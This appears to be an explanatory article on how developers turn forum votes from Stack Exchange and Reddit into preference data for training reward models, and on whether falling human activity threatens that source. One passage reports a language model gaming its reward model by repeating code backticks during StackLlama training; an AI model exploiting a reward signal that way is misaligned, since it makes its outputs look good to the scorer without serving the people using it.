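# Can public forums remain a source of human preference data once AI writes and votes?

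## How do forum votes become training data?

Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt people liked better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, once a model already produces fluent text. Some of it comes from paid workers who compare answers one pair at a time. Some comes from public forums, including Reddit, Quora and above all Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites best known for Stack Overflow, its site for programmers. Readers of these forums have voted on one another's answers for well over a decade without pay. Language models can now write such answers and software can cast such votes, so it is unclear whether the forums can remain a source of human preference data.

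### What the data is for

The standard procedure for using preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against a correct answer. A developer can check a sum or test a piece of code, but has no such check for whether an explanation is clear. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for what people like in an answer, so developers use comparisons between answers as a proxy. Comparisons are also fairly easy to get, since most people can tell which of two poems or proofs is better long before they could write either.

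Each item in this data is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Developers use many pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score that predicts whether people would prefer it. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a manual for a popular training library, explains why hardly any developers ask people directly instead: people would have to rate new samples after every round of training. A reward model can score those samples automatically.

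To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that A would win about 73 of 100 comparisons with B. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

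Training then checks the prediction against the label. The penalty for each pair, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. This works out as:

loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred)))

If people preferred A, the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)), about 0.31. If they preferred B, it is log(1 + e), about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. Each pair pushes on the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome people didn't choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. In this example, a label that contradicts the model therefore pushes almost three times as hard as one that agrees with it, whether or not the label is correct.

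Developers use the finished reward model to guide the language model's answers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, in which the language model writes several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Another method, best-of-N sampling, saves the computation of training by leaving the language model unchanged. It generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score.

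Either way, the language model inherits whatever the reward model has learned, including its quirks. *StackLlama*, a guide to training Meta's LLaMA model on Stack Exchange data, gives an example. The reward sometimes shot up during training, and when the engineers looked at the text, they found mostly the same three backticks, the mark that opens a block of code, repeated over and over. Stack Exchange answers with code in them tend to rank high. The reward model had learned this pattern, and training pushed the language model toward the easiest way to exploit it.

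### From votes to pairs

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) note in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* that paid comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, and still noisy. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. A forum thread seems to provide the same kind of data for free. The question serves as the prompt, the answers as the responses, and the votes as the judgement.

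But a vote doesn't directly compare two answers. Someone who upvotes one answer may never have seen the next one, and the forum publishes only a total for each answer, usually its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Researchers therefore have to decide which differences between totals count as a preference, and they have done so in at least three ways.

The simplest rule counts any difference in votes as a preference. Wang and colleagues, a team from Alibaba and Fudan University, used each post as a prompt, randomly picked two answers with different net votes, and marked the one with more as preferred. On Stack Exchange, where the person who asked can also accept one answer, they counted acceptance as one extra upvote. This gave them about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, which had done better than Reddit and Quora in their trials. They would have had far more, but most posts had only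 one reply, which leaves nothing to compare. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset, follows much the same rule but takes at most ten pairs from each question. Five answers with different totals yield ten pairs, so the cap affects only questions with more than five answers.

An older recipe, from the AI company Anthropic, is less literal about the totals. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a large stock of cheap pairs on which to train a reward model before moving on to a small stock of expensive ones. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as follows:

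- Take the base-2 logarithm of one plus the answer's upvotes, and round it to the nearest whole number.
- Add 1 if the asker accepted the answer.
- If the number of upvotes is negative, make the score −1. (A count of upvotes cannot be negative, so "upvotes" here must mean net votes.)

They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions without such a pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

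The logarithm makes small differences in votes matter only when vote counts are low. Answers with one and two votes score 1 and 2 and can form a pair, while answers with 50 and 80 votes both score 6 and cannot. The rule also gives the asker much more influence than Wang and colleagues' rule does. The extra point for an accepted answer roughly equals a doubling of votes on a base-2 scale, so an accepted answer with 20 votes ties with an unaccepted one with 40. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the accepted answer would score 21 and lose.

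Askell and colleagues added another step, called binarization. From each pair in which A beat B, they made two new pairs by putting the label "good" or "bad" in front of the text. In the first, A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad". In the second, B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". The reward model then learns something closer to good-or-bad than to a full ranking. Their explanation for the improvement is that a ranking learned from one source can conflict with the ranking in the next, and the model then has to unlearn it.

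For Reddit they used a simpler method. They took two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment and preferred the thread whose last comment had more upvotes. They used only subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they thought had the best data, and removed comments by bots.

### Why the time of an answer matters

Neither rule accounts for when an answer was posted. An early answer has more time to collect votes, and more people see it. It may end up with more votes than a later answer because it is better, or only because it was posted first.

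Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, SHP, around this problem. It holds about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, and a pair gets in only if the later comment has the higher score. A comment that came second and still won cannot owe its win to a head start. (The published list of criteria has the order the wrong way round, but the explanation above it and the data fields agree that the preferred comment is the later one.)

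For example, a question might have three answers. The first is posted at 9:00 and ends with 40 net votes, the second at 11:00 with 55, and the third at 13:00 with 12.

| Possible pair | Net-vote rule | Askell and colleagues | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 answer (55) over 9:00 answer (40) | Kept | Eligible, scores 6 and 5 | Kept |
| 9:00 answer (40) over 13:00 answer (12) | Kept | Eligible, scores 5 and 4 | Dropped |
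| 11:00 answer (55) over 13:00 answer (12) | Kept | Eligible, scores 6 and 4 | Dropped |

The net-vote rule keeps all three pairs. Askell and colleagues could have drawn any of them but would not have used all three. SHP keeps only the pair in which the 11:00 answer outscored the 9:00 one despite being posted two hours later. It discards both pairs that include the 13:00 answer, which may be the worst of the three but also had the least time to collect votes.

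That is a lot of data to throw away, and the rule is fairly crude because it uses only the order of the answers, not the gap between them. A two-hour lead counts against an answer as much on a question people read for ten years as on one they stop reading the same day. The rule also makes the preferred answer the later one in practically every pair. People who answer late can read earlier answers and correct or add to them, so a reward model might learn to favor the features of late answers for their own sake. Still, for a site like Reddit, where a thread may get most of its readers in a day, the trade-off seems sensible.

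One pair from the data illustrates the rule. Someone on a cooking subreddit asked how to separate raspberries into individual seeds. A comment suggesting an enzyme that breaks down cellulose scored 340. A comment posted two seconds earlier, about how raspberry stains fade from a dress, scored 166. The two-second head start was negligible, and voters favoured the comment that answered the question.

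SHP has other filters besides timing. The Stanford team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people value answers for being helpful and where the answers have some objective basis, so it included r/askscience but not r/AskAmericans. Each post must be unedited, date from before 2023 and have a score of at least 10. Each comment needs a score of at least 2, which on Reddit means one more upvote than downvotes, and can't be from a moderator. The team also took at most 50 comments from any post, since 50 comments can make up to 1,225 pairs and a few giant threads could otherwise dominate the dataset.

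The successor, *SHP-2*, applies the same timing rule to 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites and has 4.8 million pairs. It uses lower thresholds for Stack Exchange, on the reasoning that stricter moderation there already filters out some posts. It even includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, because these are more likely to be wrong than abusive.

The builders of these datasets disagree about whether a close result, such as three votes to two, shows a real preference or an accident. The Stanford team advises caution. On the cooking subreddit, they got better predictions by training only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from any post. Wang and colleagues sorted their Stack Exchange pairs by the size of the gap, trained on each group separately, and concluded that the gap makes no real difference. Their results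 did vary a little. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, pairs one or two votes apart gave 79.9 percent accuracy, against 84 to 85 percent for wider gaps, while on RM-Bench, a similar test, the close pairs did best.

These findings may not conflict. The Stanford team measured how well a model predicts other Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues measured how well it does on tests unrelated to forums. A gap of two votes can also be a large ratio, such as three votes to one. Either way, the formula doesn't use the margin once a pair is in the dataset, so a win by one vote gets the same label as a win by a thousand.

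### What every recipe takes for granted

Votes were a flawed measure of quality long before chatbots. A good joke or a popular opinion can outscore a correct answer. The Stanford team warns that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. Readers also see the current score before they vote, which sways them. The timing rule addresses only the head start that earlier comments get.

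Despite these flaws, a vote at least gave some information about a person. Every recipe above is based on the assumption that people both wrote and judged the answers. Askell and colleagues describe both texts in each of their pairs as human-written, and the Stanford team presents SHP as naturally occurring human writing with collective human preferences attached. That assumption was mostly safe at the time.

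The recipes do little to enforce it. Askell and colleagues removed bots from the Reddit data, which is a check on who wrote the comments. None of the recipes checks who voted, and it is hard to see how one could from vote totals alone. A row of SHP holds the text, time and score of two comments and some bookkeeping, but nothing about the voters. If software cast 30 of an answer's 55 votes, the row looks the same as if people had cast them all, and the pair goes into the Bradley–Terry loss with the same weight.

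The assumptions can also fail separately, and each failure damages the data differently. Many well-regarded preference datasets contain no human-written answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a language model wrote the responses and people chose between them, and researchers readily treat the result as human preference data. But if people wrote the answers and software voted on them, the label no longer records what anybody liked.

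Stack Overflow markets its archive to AI developers as more than 58 million "human-generated" questions and answers, together with the feedback users and moderators gave on them.

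## What do forum votes offer that other preference data does not?

Contaminated votes would be a minor problem if the votes were easy to replace. Developers can instead pay people to compare answers, ask a language model to compare them (an AI judge), or, in mathematics and programming, often check whether an answer is right. Forum votes are cheap and plentiful, but that only matters if a reward model can learn something useful from them, preferably something it couldn't learn elsewhere.

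### Some forums teach more than others

Before settling on Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model separately on each set, and compared the resulting reward models on five benchmarks. Each benchmark contains pairs in which one answer is known to be better, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

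RewardBench and RM-Bench are the general tests mentioned earlier. PPE-Human uses choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, mostly in mathematics, code and science. RMB uses labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced and people verified. For comparison, the team added ArmoRM, an open reward model trained on a mixture of existing preference datasets. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

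| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Math Stack Exchange only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |

Stack Exchange beat the other forums on every test, and it beat ArmoRM on two of the five. Reddit's 55.1 on PPE-Human is not much better than guessing. The oddest result is that a reward model trained only on Math Stack Exchange votes predicted the choices of ordinary chatbot users as well as one trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer across topics. Voters on a mathematics site may reward qualities that people like everywhere, such as clarity and completeness.

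A simple filter raised Quora's low scores. Wang and colleagues had an existing reward model score each Quora pair and discarded the pairs in which its ranking differed from the vote. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0 to 85.4 percent, slightly above Stack Exchange's. The same filter raised Stack Exchange's accuracy only from 84.4 to 84.9 percent, which they attributed to stricter moderation there. But a filter like this can also replace the voters' preferences with the reward model's scores. Even if the votes were random, the ones left after filtering would all match the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues recognized this risk and argued against filtering, saying that votes that seem to contradict each other often reflect real differences in what people prefer.

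### What fifteen million pairs improved

The team trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked their loss on twelve test sets. Training on more votes helped on some tests but not on others.

Forum votes helped most reliably on adversarial tests, in which the worse answer looks good but contains a planted error or misses the point of the question. The loss on these tests fell as a power law for all three models, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same proportion. On the six tests with a right answer, the benefit depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six.

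More votes didn't help on the three subjective tests, which used choices from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, and labels from GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off, and in some cases it rose.

Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason. Early in training, the reward model correctly judged 82 percent of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57 percent of those in which the shorter one had. With more data it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so it came to depend less on length. Chatbot Arena's users and GPT-4 are more easily swayed by long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that depends less on length will disagree with them more often. Once the team controlled for length and formatting, the largest model mostly did better than the middle one, but more data still didn't help, and the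 team didn't explain why.

More votes made the reward model better at spotting bad answers, but not at predicting which of two decent answers people would prefer. This makes the extra votes less useful, because developers increasingly have other ways to catch bad answers. As Wang and colleagues point out, developers can score mathematics and code with fixed rules and check facts by looking them up. They still need reward models mainly for subjective matters, where the researchers expect better annotation to help more than additional votes.

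The votes were still useful as a first stage of training, which is how Askell and colleagues had used them. Wang and colleagues trained the vote-trained models further on three existing preference datasets and compared them with models that had not been trained on votes. Votes seem to help most when a developer has little other preference data. After about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the largest model's accuracy on RM-Bench's code questions was 69.3 percent with the votes and 60.8 without. On PPE's mathematics questions it was 77.2 against 69.9, and on PPE-Human 66.7 against 64.8. With a dataset of 800,000 pairs, the advantage on PPE-Human shrank to 0.8 points, and on RM-Bench's mathematics questions the vote-trained model did slightly worse.

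The most practical test took place inside Alibaba, where Wang and several colleagues worked on the Qwen models. They trained two reward models on the company's own preference data, after first training one of them on the votes, and used each to train a language model. On the company's internal benchmarks, the votes raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 61.2 to 66.2 for following instructions. Gains in mathematics and open-ended questions were smaller. Creative writing improved even though the votes had helped little on subjective tests.

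These results don't show that the votes had to come from people. The reward models without votes had no first stage of training. Developers would most want to see a comparison with models first trained on 15 million pairs labelled by an AI judge, which nobody in the project tried.

### Preferences that are hard to write down

An AI judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "answers the question directly" or "explains each step". A judge with a good enough rubric could stand in for the voters if people can say what they like in an answer, but the rubric will leave out any preference they can't put into words.

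Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much such a judge would miss. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Nobody made these judgements for a study. They include decisions by gatekeepers, such as an editor accepting a paper, selections by experts, such as prizes, and what the team calls community votes, including upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange.

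For each of 42 prediction tasks, they built three kinds of model:

- One uses only programs that check features of the text, such as whether code passes its tests.
- One adds rubric criteria, which a language model scores.
- The full model is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, with the option of using the criteria as well.

If the full model predicts better than the rubric model, it has picked up something that the rubrics leave out. The team measures prediction by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people did not prefer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of the predictable preference that the rubrics capture is then:

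share = (AUROC of rubric model − 0.5) / (AUROC of full model − 0.5)

For example, members of the subreddit r/WritingPrompts write short stories in response to a prompt, and readers vote on them. The rubric model scored 0.665 at predicting the upvotes and the full model scored 0.792, where chance is 0.5. The rubric model therefore achieved 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57 percent, of the full model's improvement over chance. The remaining 43 percent came from a pattern in what readers liked that no criterion in the rubric expressed.

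Across the dataset, community votes were the hardest preferences to put into written criteria, and experts' selections were the easiest. In fiction, the rubrics captured everything the full model could predict about experts' best-of lists, but 57 percent of what it could predict about readers' upvotes. The differences were smaller in academia, where the rubrics captured 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. The gap between the rubrics and the full model also tended to grow with the number of people who took part in a judgement. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that groups share norms that change too often for anyone to write down.

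The team tried to rule out weak rubrics as the explanation. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the rubric model's score from 0.607 to 0.665. Using a method from ecology for counting animals that haven't been caught, they estimated that adding the undiscovered criteria would raise it to at most 0.668. They also estimated that a perfect judge would add at most 0.031 on any task. But no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor might have thought of a criterion that the automatic search missed.

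The full model could also have been predicting votes from features other than quality, such as a story's genre. As the team controlled for more of these features, the model's score on the Reddit stories fell from 0.79 toward 0.73. If the rubric model's score stayed the same, that would cut the gap between the two models roughly in half. There does seem to be a gap, but its size is less certain.

"Community votes" is also a broad category that includes citations, follower counts and lists of most-read articles, which are not votes in the sense that matters here. Forum votes themselves vary a lot. On r/Jokes, the rubrics captured about 85 percent of what the full model could predict. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to explain.

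The results for Stack Exchange are mixed. The team counted how often each model's top choice from a group of competing texts was one that people had chosen. For accepted answers on Math Stack Exchange, this happened about 7 percentage points more often with the full model than with the rubric model. For votes on the same site, the difference was only 1.4 points, so a developer who replaced those voters with a rubric would usually get the same winner. Replacing them with a correctness check would probably work much worse. Programs meant to check the mathematics barely predicted which answers the askers accepted, with an AUROC of at most 0.55, while rubric criteria such as a brief and clear argument reached about 0.65.

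Small differences can grow once a developer trains a language model against a rubric, because training pushes toward whatever the rubric rewards. Spangher and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that involved no such training. They generated many responses to the same prompt with language models, then ranked them with both the rubric model and the full model. The full model's top-ranked response fell around the 70th percentile of the rubric model's ranking, while the rubric model's top-ranked response reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's, so choosing by the full model gave up less of what the other model measures.

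One prompt was for a story about a necromancer. The rubric model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model's top choice was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's choice about tenth out of 22. No reader voted on these stories, so we can't be certain that the full model's ranking was right.

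### Can an AI judge predict the votes?

Many developers ask a chatbot which answer is better without giving it a long rubric. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for fiction. It used 2,480 test pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, each pair written for the same prompt, and asked ten language models to pick the story that readers had preferred.

Each story in a pair had at least 10 upvotes. The winner had to lead by a clear margin and, as in SHP, to have been posted later than the loser. The longer story won 65 percent of the time, so pairs were removed until length no longer predicted the winner.

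The best judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters on 73 percent of the pairs. Other large models agreed on about 70 percent, and the smallest on 58 to 60 percent. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 43,827 pairs of older stories from the same subreddit reached 78 percent. The test was fair to the judges because the team tried several prompts, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit.

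A gap of five points is modest, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so today's models may well have closed it. The reward model also had an advantage because it learned from the same community that produced the test. But the votes provide that advantage by recording what a particular group of readers likes, which the chatbots had only partly learned from their other training data.

The team also trained judge models that answer "A" or "B" instead of giving a score. They did about as well as the reward model, but their accuracy dropped to 72 percent when they had to write out their reasoning first. This fits the idea that readers can't fully explain their taste. However, the judges had learned to reason by copying GPT-4.1, whose explanations may have been poor.

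A reward model trained on Reddit's votes was of some use outside Reddit. Fein and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 paid readers compared the two, they preferred the reward model's top pick 57 percent of the time and its bottom pick 41 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. Still, 57 percent is a modest result for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

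Another experiment by Fein and colleagues may help explain Reddit's poor showing in Wang and colleagues' trial. They trained a smaller model on 395,000 pairs of stories, matched without regard to when the stories appeared, and its accuracy levelled off at 65 percent. With the timing rule but no correction for length, it reached 70 percent. Their own training set, which used both, produced better results still, though it was a fraction of the size. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the test pairs follow the same rules. But Wang and colleagues used neither rule, so their trial may have underestimated how useful carefully selected Reddit data can be.

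### Managing without forum votes

Some of the best open reward models use almost no forum data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. A language model had written the prompt, the responses or both in more than 99 percent of the pairs, so ordinary forum threads make up less than 1 percent. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 26 million of these pairs. It averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 percent for the best earlier open model in their comparison, which was almost nine times as large.

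They also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets to compare them. The 39 don't include SHP or any dataset named after Stack Exchange, though several are mixtures that may contain forum pairs. The closest is eli5_rlhf, apparently named after the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive. The model trained on it averaged 64.7 percent and ranked 22nd. The best dataset, a mixture that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its OLMo 2 model, averaged 69.4 percent.

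The Reddit dataset ranked twenty-second, but it scored slightly higher than HelpSteer2 (63.6), which used trained annotators, and higher than two collections of Chatbot Arena votes (62.5 and 61.7). HelpSteer2's successor, HelpSteer3, scored considerably higher (68.2). The datasets differ greatly in size, so the ranking doesn't show how useful a single pair from each is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most labels in such benchmarks come from AI or automatic checks, which probably favours data made the same way.

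Even so, a developer who wants a high score on the standard benchmarks doesn't need forum votes, though Skywork did need people to check its preference pairs. In an early experiment, checking by language models raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while checking by people raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds of curation, the version with human guidance reached 83.0 and the version without it 74.5. Liu and colleagues also compared labels from language models alone, and from people without AI tools, with labels their annotators had carefully verified. On objective questions, the models agreed with the verified labels 75 percent of the time and the people 81 percent. On subjective questions the figures were 63 and 76 percent, so the models were further behind where taste mattered more.

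Skywork got this human judgement from fewer than 20 trained annotators, who followed written guidelines for each pair. They prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it leaves out much of what Spangher and colleagues were trying to measure. Liu and colleagues concede that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

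Paid judgement is also hard to scale, mainly because it is slow. Skywork's annotators produced at most about 3,000 labels a week, and at that speed they would need nearly a century to make 15 million comparisons. Stack Exchange's archive already holds that many, though few people are now adding to it. Price is a smaller obstacle. At Skywork's rates of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotation, 15 million comparisons would cost between $1.5 million and $10.5 million, which a large laboratory could afford but a university group could not.

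The leading laboratories disclose little about their preference data, so it is unknown how much they rely on forum votes. Alibaba's experiment shows that at least one major developer has tested forum votes in its training and found them useful. Even Wang and colleagues, who describe their forum pairs in detail, call the rest of the mix "in-house preference data" and don't say where it came from.

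## Are people still asking and answering in public?

A forum can supply new preference data only while people keep asking questions, answering them and voting. People have nearly stopped doing this on Stack Overflow, by far the largest site in the Stack Exchange network. On Reddit, people seem to post at least as often as before chatbots arrived, though the evidence covers only some communities.

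### How far Stack Overflow has fallen

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives monthly counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. Programmers asked 207,204 questions in March 2014, the busiest month in Stack Overflow's history. They asked 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, which is 99.3 percent below the peak. The yearly totals show when most of the loss happened:

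| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In all of 2025, people asked fewer questions than in an average month of 2016.

Published question counts for the same month often differ, mostly because of deletion. The Data Explorer's main table omits questions that users or moderators have deleted, so a month's count falls as more of its questions are deleted. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses a copy of the data ending in 2022, gives 209,224 questions for March 2014, about 2,000 more than the Data Explorer now shows. The blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, which uses Stack Exchange's official API, gives 207,189 for the same month. For July 2026, the post gives 1,346 and PPC Land gives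 1,442.

Stack Overflow's question count for a recent month can fall quickly as questions are removed. Techzine Global's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but only 3,314 of them remained by August 2026. The earlier count is closer to the number of questions people asked, and the later count is closer to the number a developer can still use.

One widely repeated figure is wrong for a different reason: it treats a partial month as a full one. On 5 January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported that monthly volume had collapsed to about 300 questions. The query behind the chart, which nixCraft (2026) posted on the social network Mastodon, groups questions by calendar month and doesn't exclude the month in progress. The site received 2,910 questions in January 2026, or about 94 a day, so 300 is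 roughly what it would have received in the first three days.

The supply of preference pairs also depends on answers, and most questions attract few. The whole archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, or 1.5 answers per question. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, collected 1.8 million questions and 2.5 million answers from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it, or 1.37 answers per question. The programmer jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, included deleted posts and put the ratio below 1 from 2020 onward. These two ratios could both be right if most of the deleted questions had no answers.

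There is less evidence on votes. The fullest comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), which uses each post's net votes five weeks after it appeared. The shares of answers with positive, zero and negative totals did not change after ChatGPT's release. A chart in an earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), shows that posts averaged less than one upvote in their first five weeks, both before and after the release. So even when the site was busy, a new thread took a while to build up the differences in votes that preference datasets use.

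Both versions stop in mid-2023, when Stack Overflow still received tens of thousands of questions a month. Extending the series is difficult because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the public data dump gives only the votes each post had collected by the day of the dump, so older posts have had longer to collect them.

### Was ChatGPT the cause?

The decline in questions on Stack Overflow began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Yearly questions fell by 39 percent between 2016 and 2022. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* dates the sustained decline to March 2018, when questions were down 14.2 percent from the year before, and attributes it to moderators who closed newcomers' questions as duplicates or as too poor to keep. Stack Overflow admitted in April 2018 that many people found the site hostile. Programmers may also have had less left to ask, since most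 of the basic questions about the popular languages already had answers.

But in 2023 alone, questions fell by 41 percent, slightly more than in the previous six years combined. Even that drop may have more than one cause. Moderators went on strike that summer over the company's policy on AI-generated posts, and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI.

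To estimate how much of the decline ChatGPT caused, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Most use difference-in-differences. They measure the change on Stack Overflow and subtract the change over the same period in a comparison group that ChatGPT should have affected less. The reliability of the result depends on the comparison group, and the studies use very different ones.

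Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, were chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The researchers treat 25 percent as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too.

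Those figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 percent, so answers must have fallen faster, though the estimate for questions was only borderline significant. Experienced users in particular cut back more on answering than on asking. The researchers suggest that answering became less rewarding once fewer people were around to notice. Losing answers is worse for preference data than losing questions, because a question with only one answer yields no pairs to compare.

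The comparison stops in May 2023. By then, language models were improving at mathematics and comparable models were becoming available in Russia and China, so the four sites no longer showed what Stack Overflow would have looked like without AI. Posting on Mathematics Stack Exchange, whose votes did so well in Wang and colleagues' trial, was expected to hold up in early 2023 because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. The site's posting figures from that time are therefore a poor guide to its condition now.

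Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared activity in Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. They found that questions dropped markedly after ChatGPT's release. They also compared the site's traffic with that of a blend of other popular websites, and estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12 percent. When they applied the year-earlier comparison to Reddit communities for programmers, they found no decline. They attribute this to people going to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot doesn't replace.

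A third team, Xue, Wang and colleagues, published two very different estimates of the average fall in questions. Their 2023 conference paper, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, put it at 2.6 percent. The 2026 journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, puts it at 14.1 percent, with the fall reaching 27.9 percent by May 2023. Both versions compare groups within Stack Overflow. The conference paper found no significant change in the score that readers gave each question, while the journal article reports a substantial rise in the quality of the remaining questions. It is hard to rely on the exact size of any of these estimates when one team's figure grew fivefold between versions.

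The differences between programming languages are better evidence that ChatGPT played a part. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell more for languages with more public code on GitHub, the main code-sharing site (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT had learned from that code. Burtch and colleagues saw a similar pattern across topics. There is no obvious reason why stricter moderation, even if it hurt some languages more than others, would have done so just after ChatGPT came out and most in the languages with the most public code.

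### Has Reddit lost its questions too?

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, argue that earlier studies lacked the right comparison. They wanted communities on the same platform, in the same months, that a chatbot could not easily replace. Before looking at any results, they sorted subreddits into four groups:

- 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, where a chatbot could supply the answer
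- 29 support communities, such as r/GriefSupport, where people want a reply from a person
- 6 curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive and r/askscience, where people ask mostly for fun
- 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where people mainly share projects and photos

The hobby communities served as the comparison group. Ibrahim and Zaki counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and again in the same months a year later, which keeps seasonal swings out of the result.

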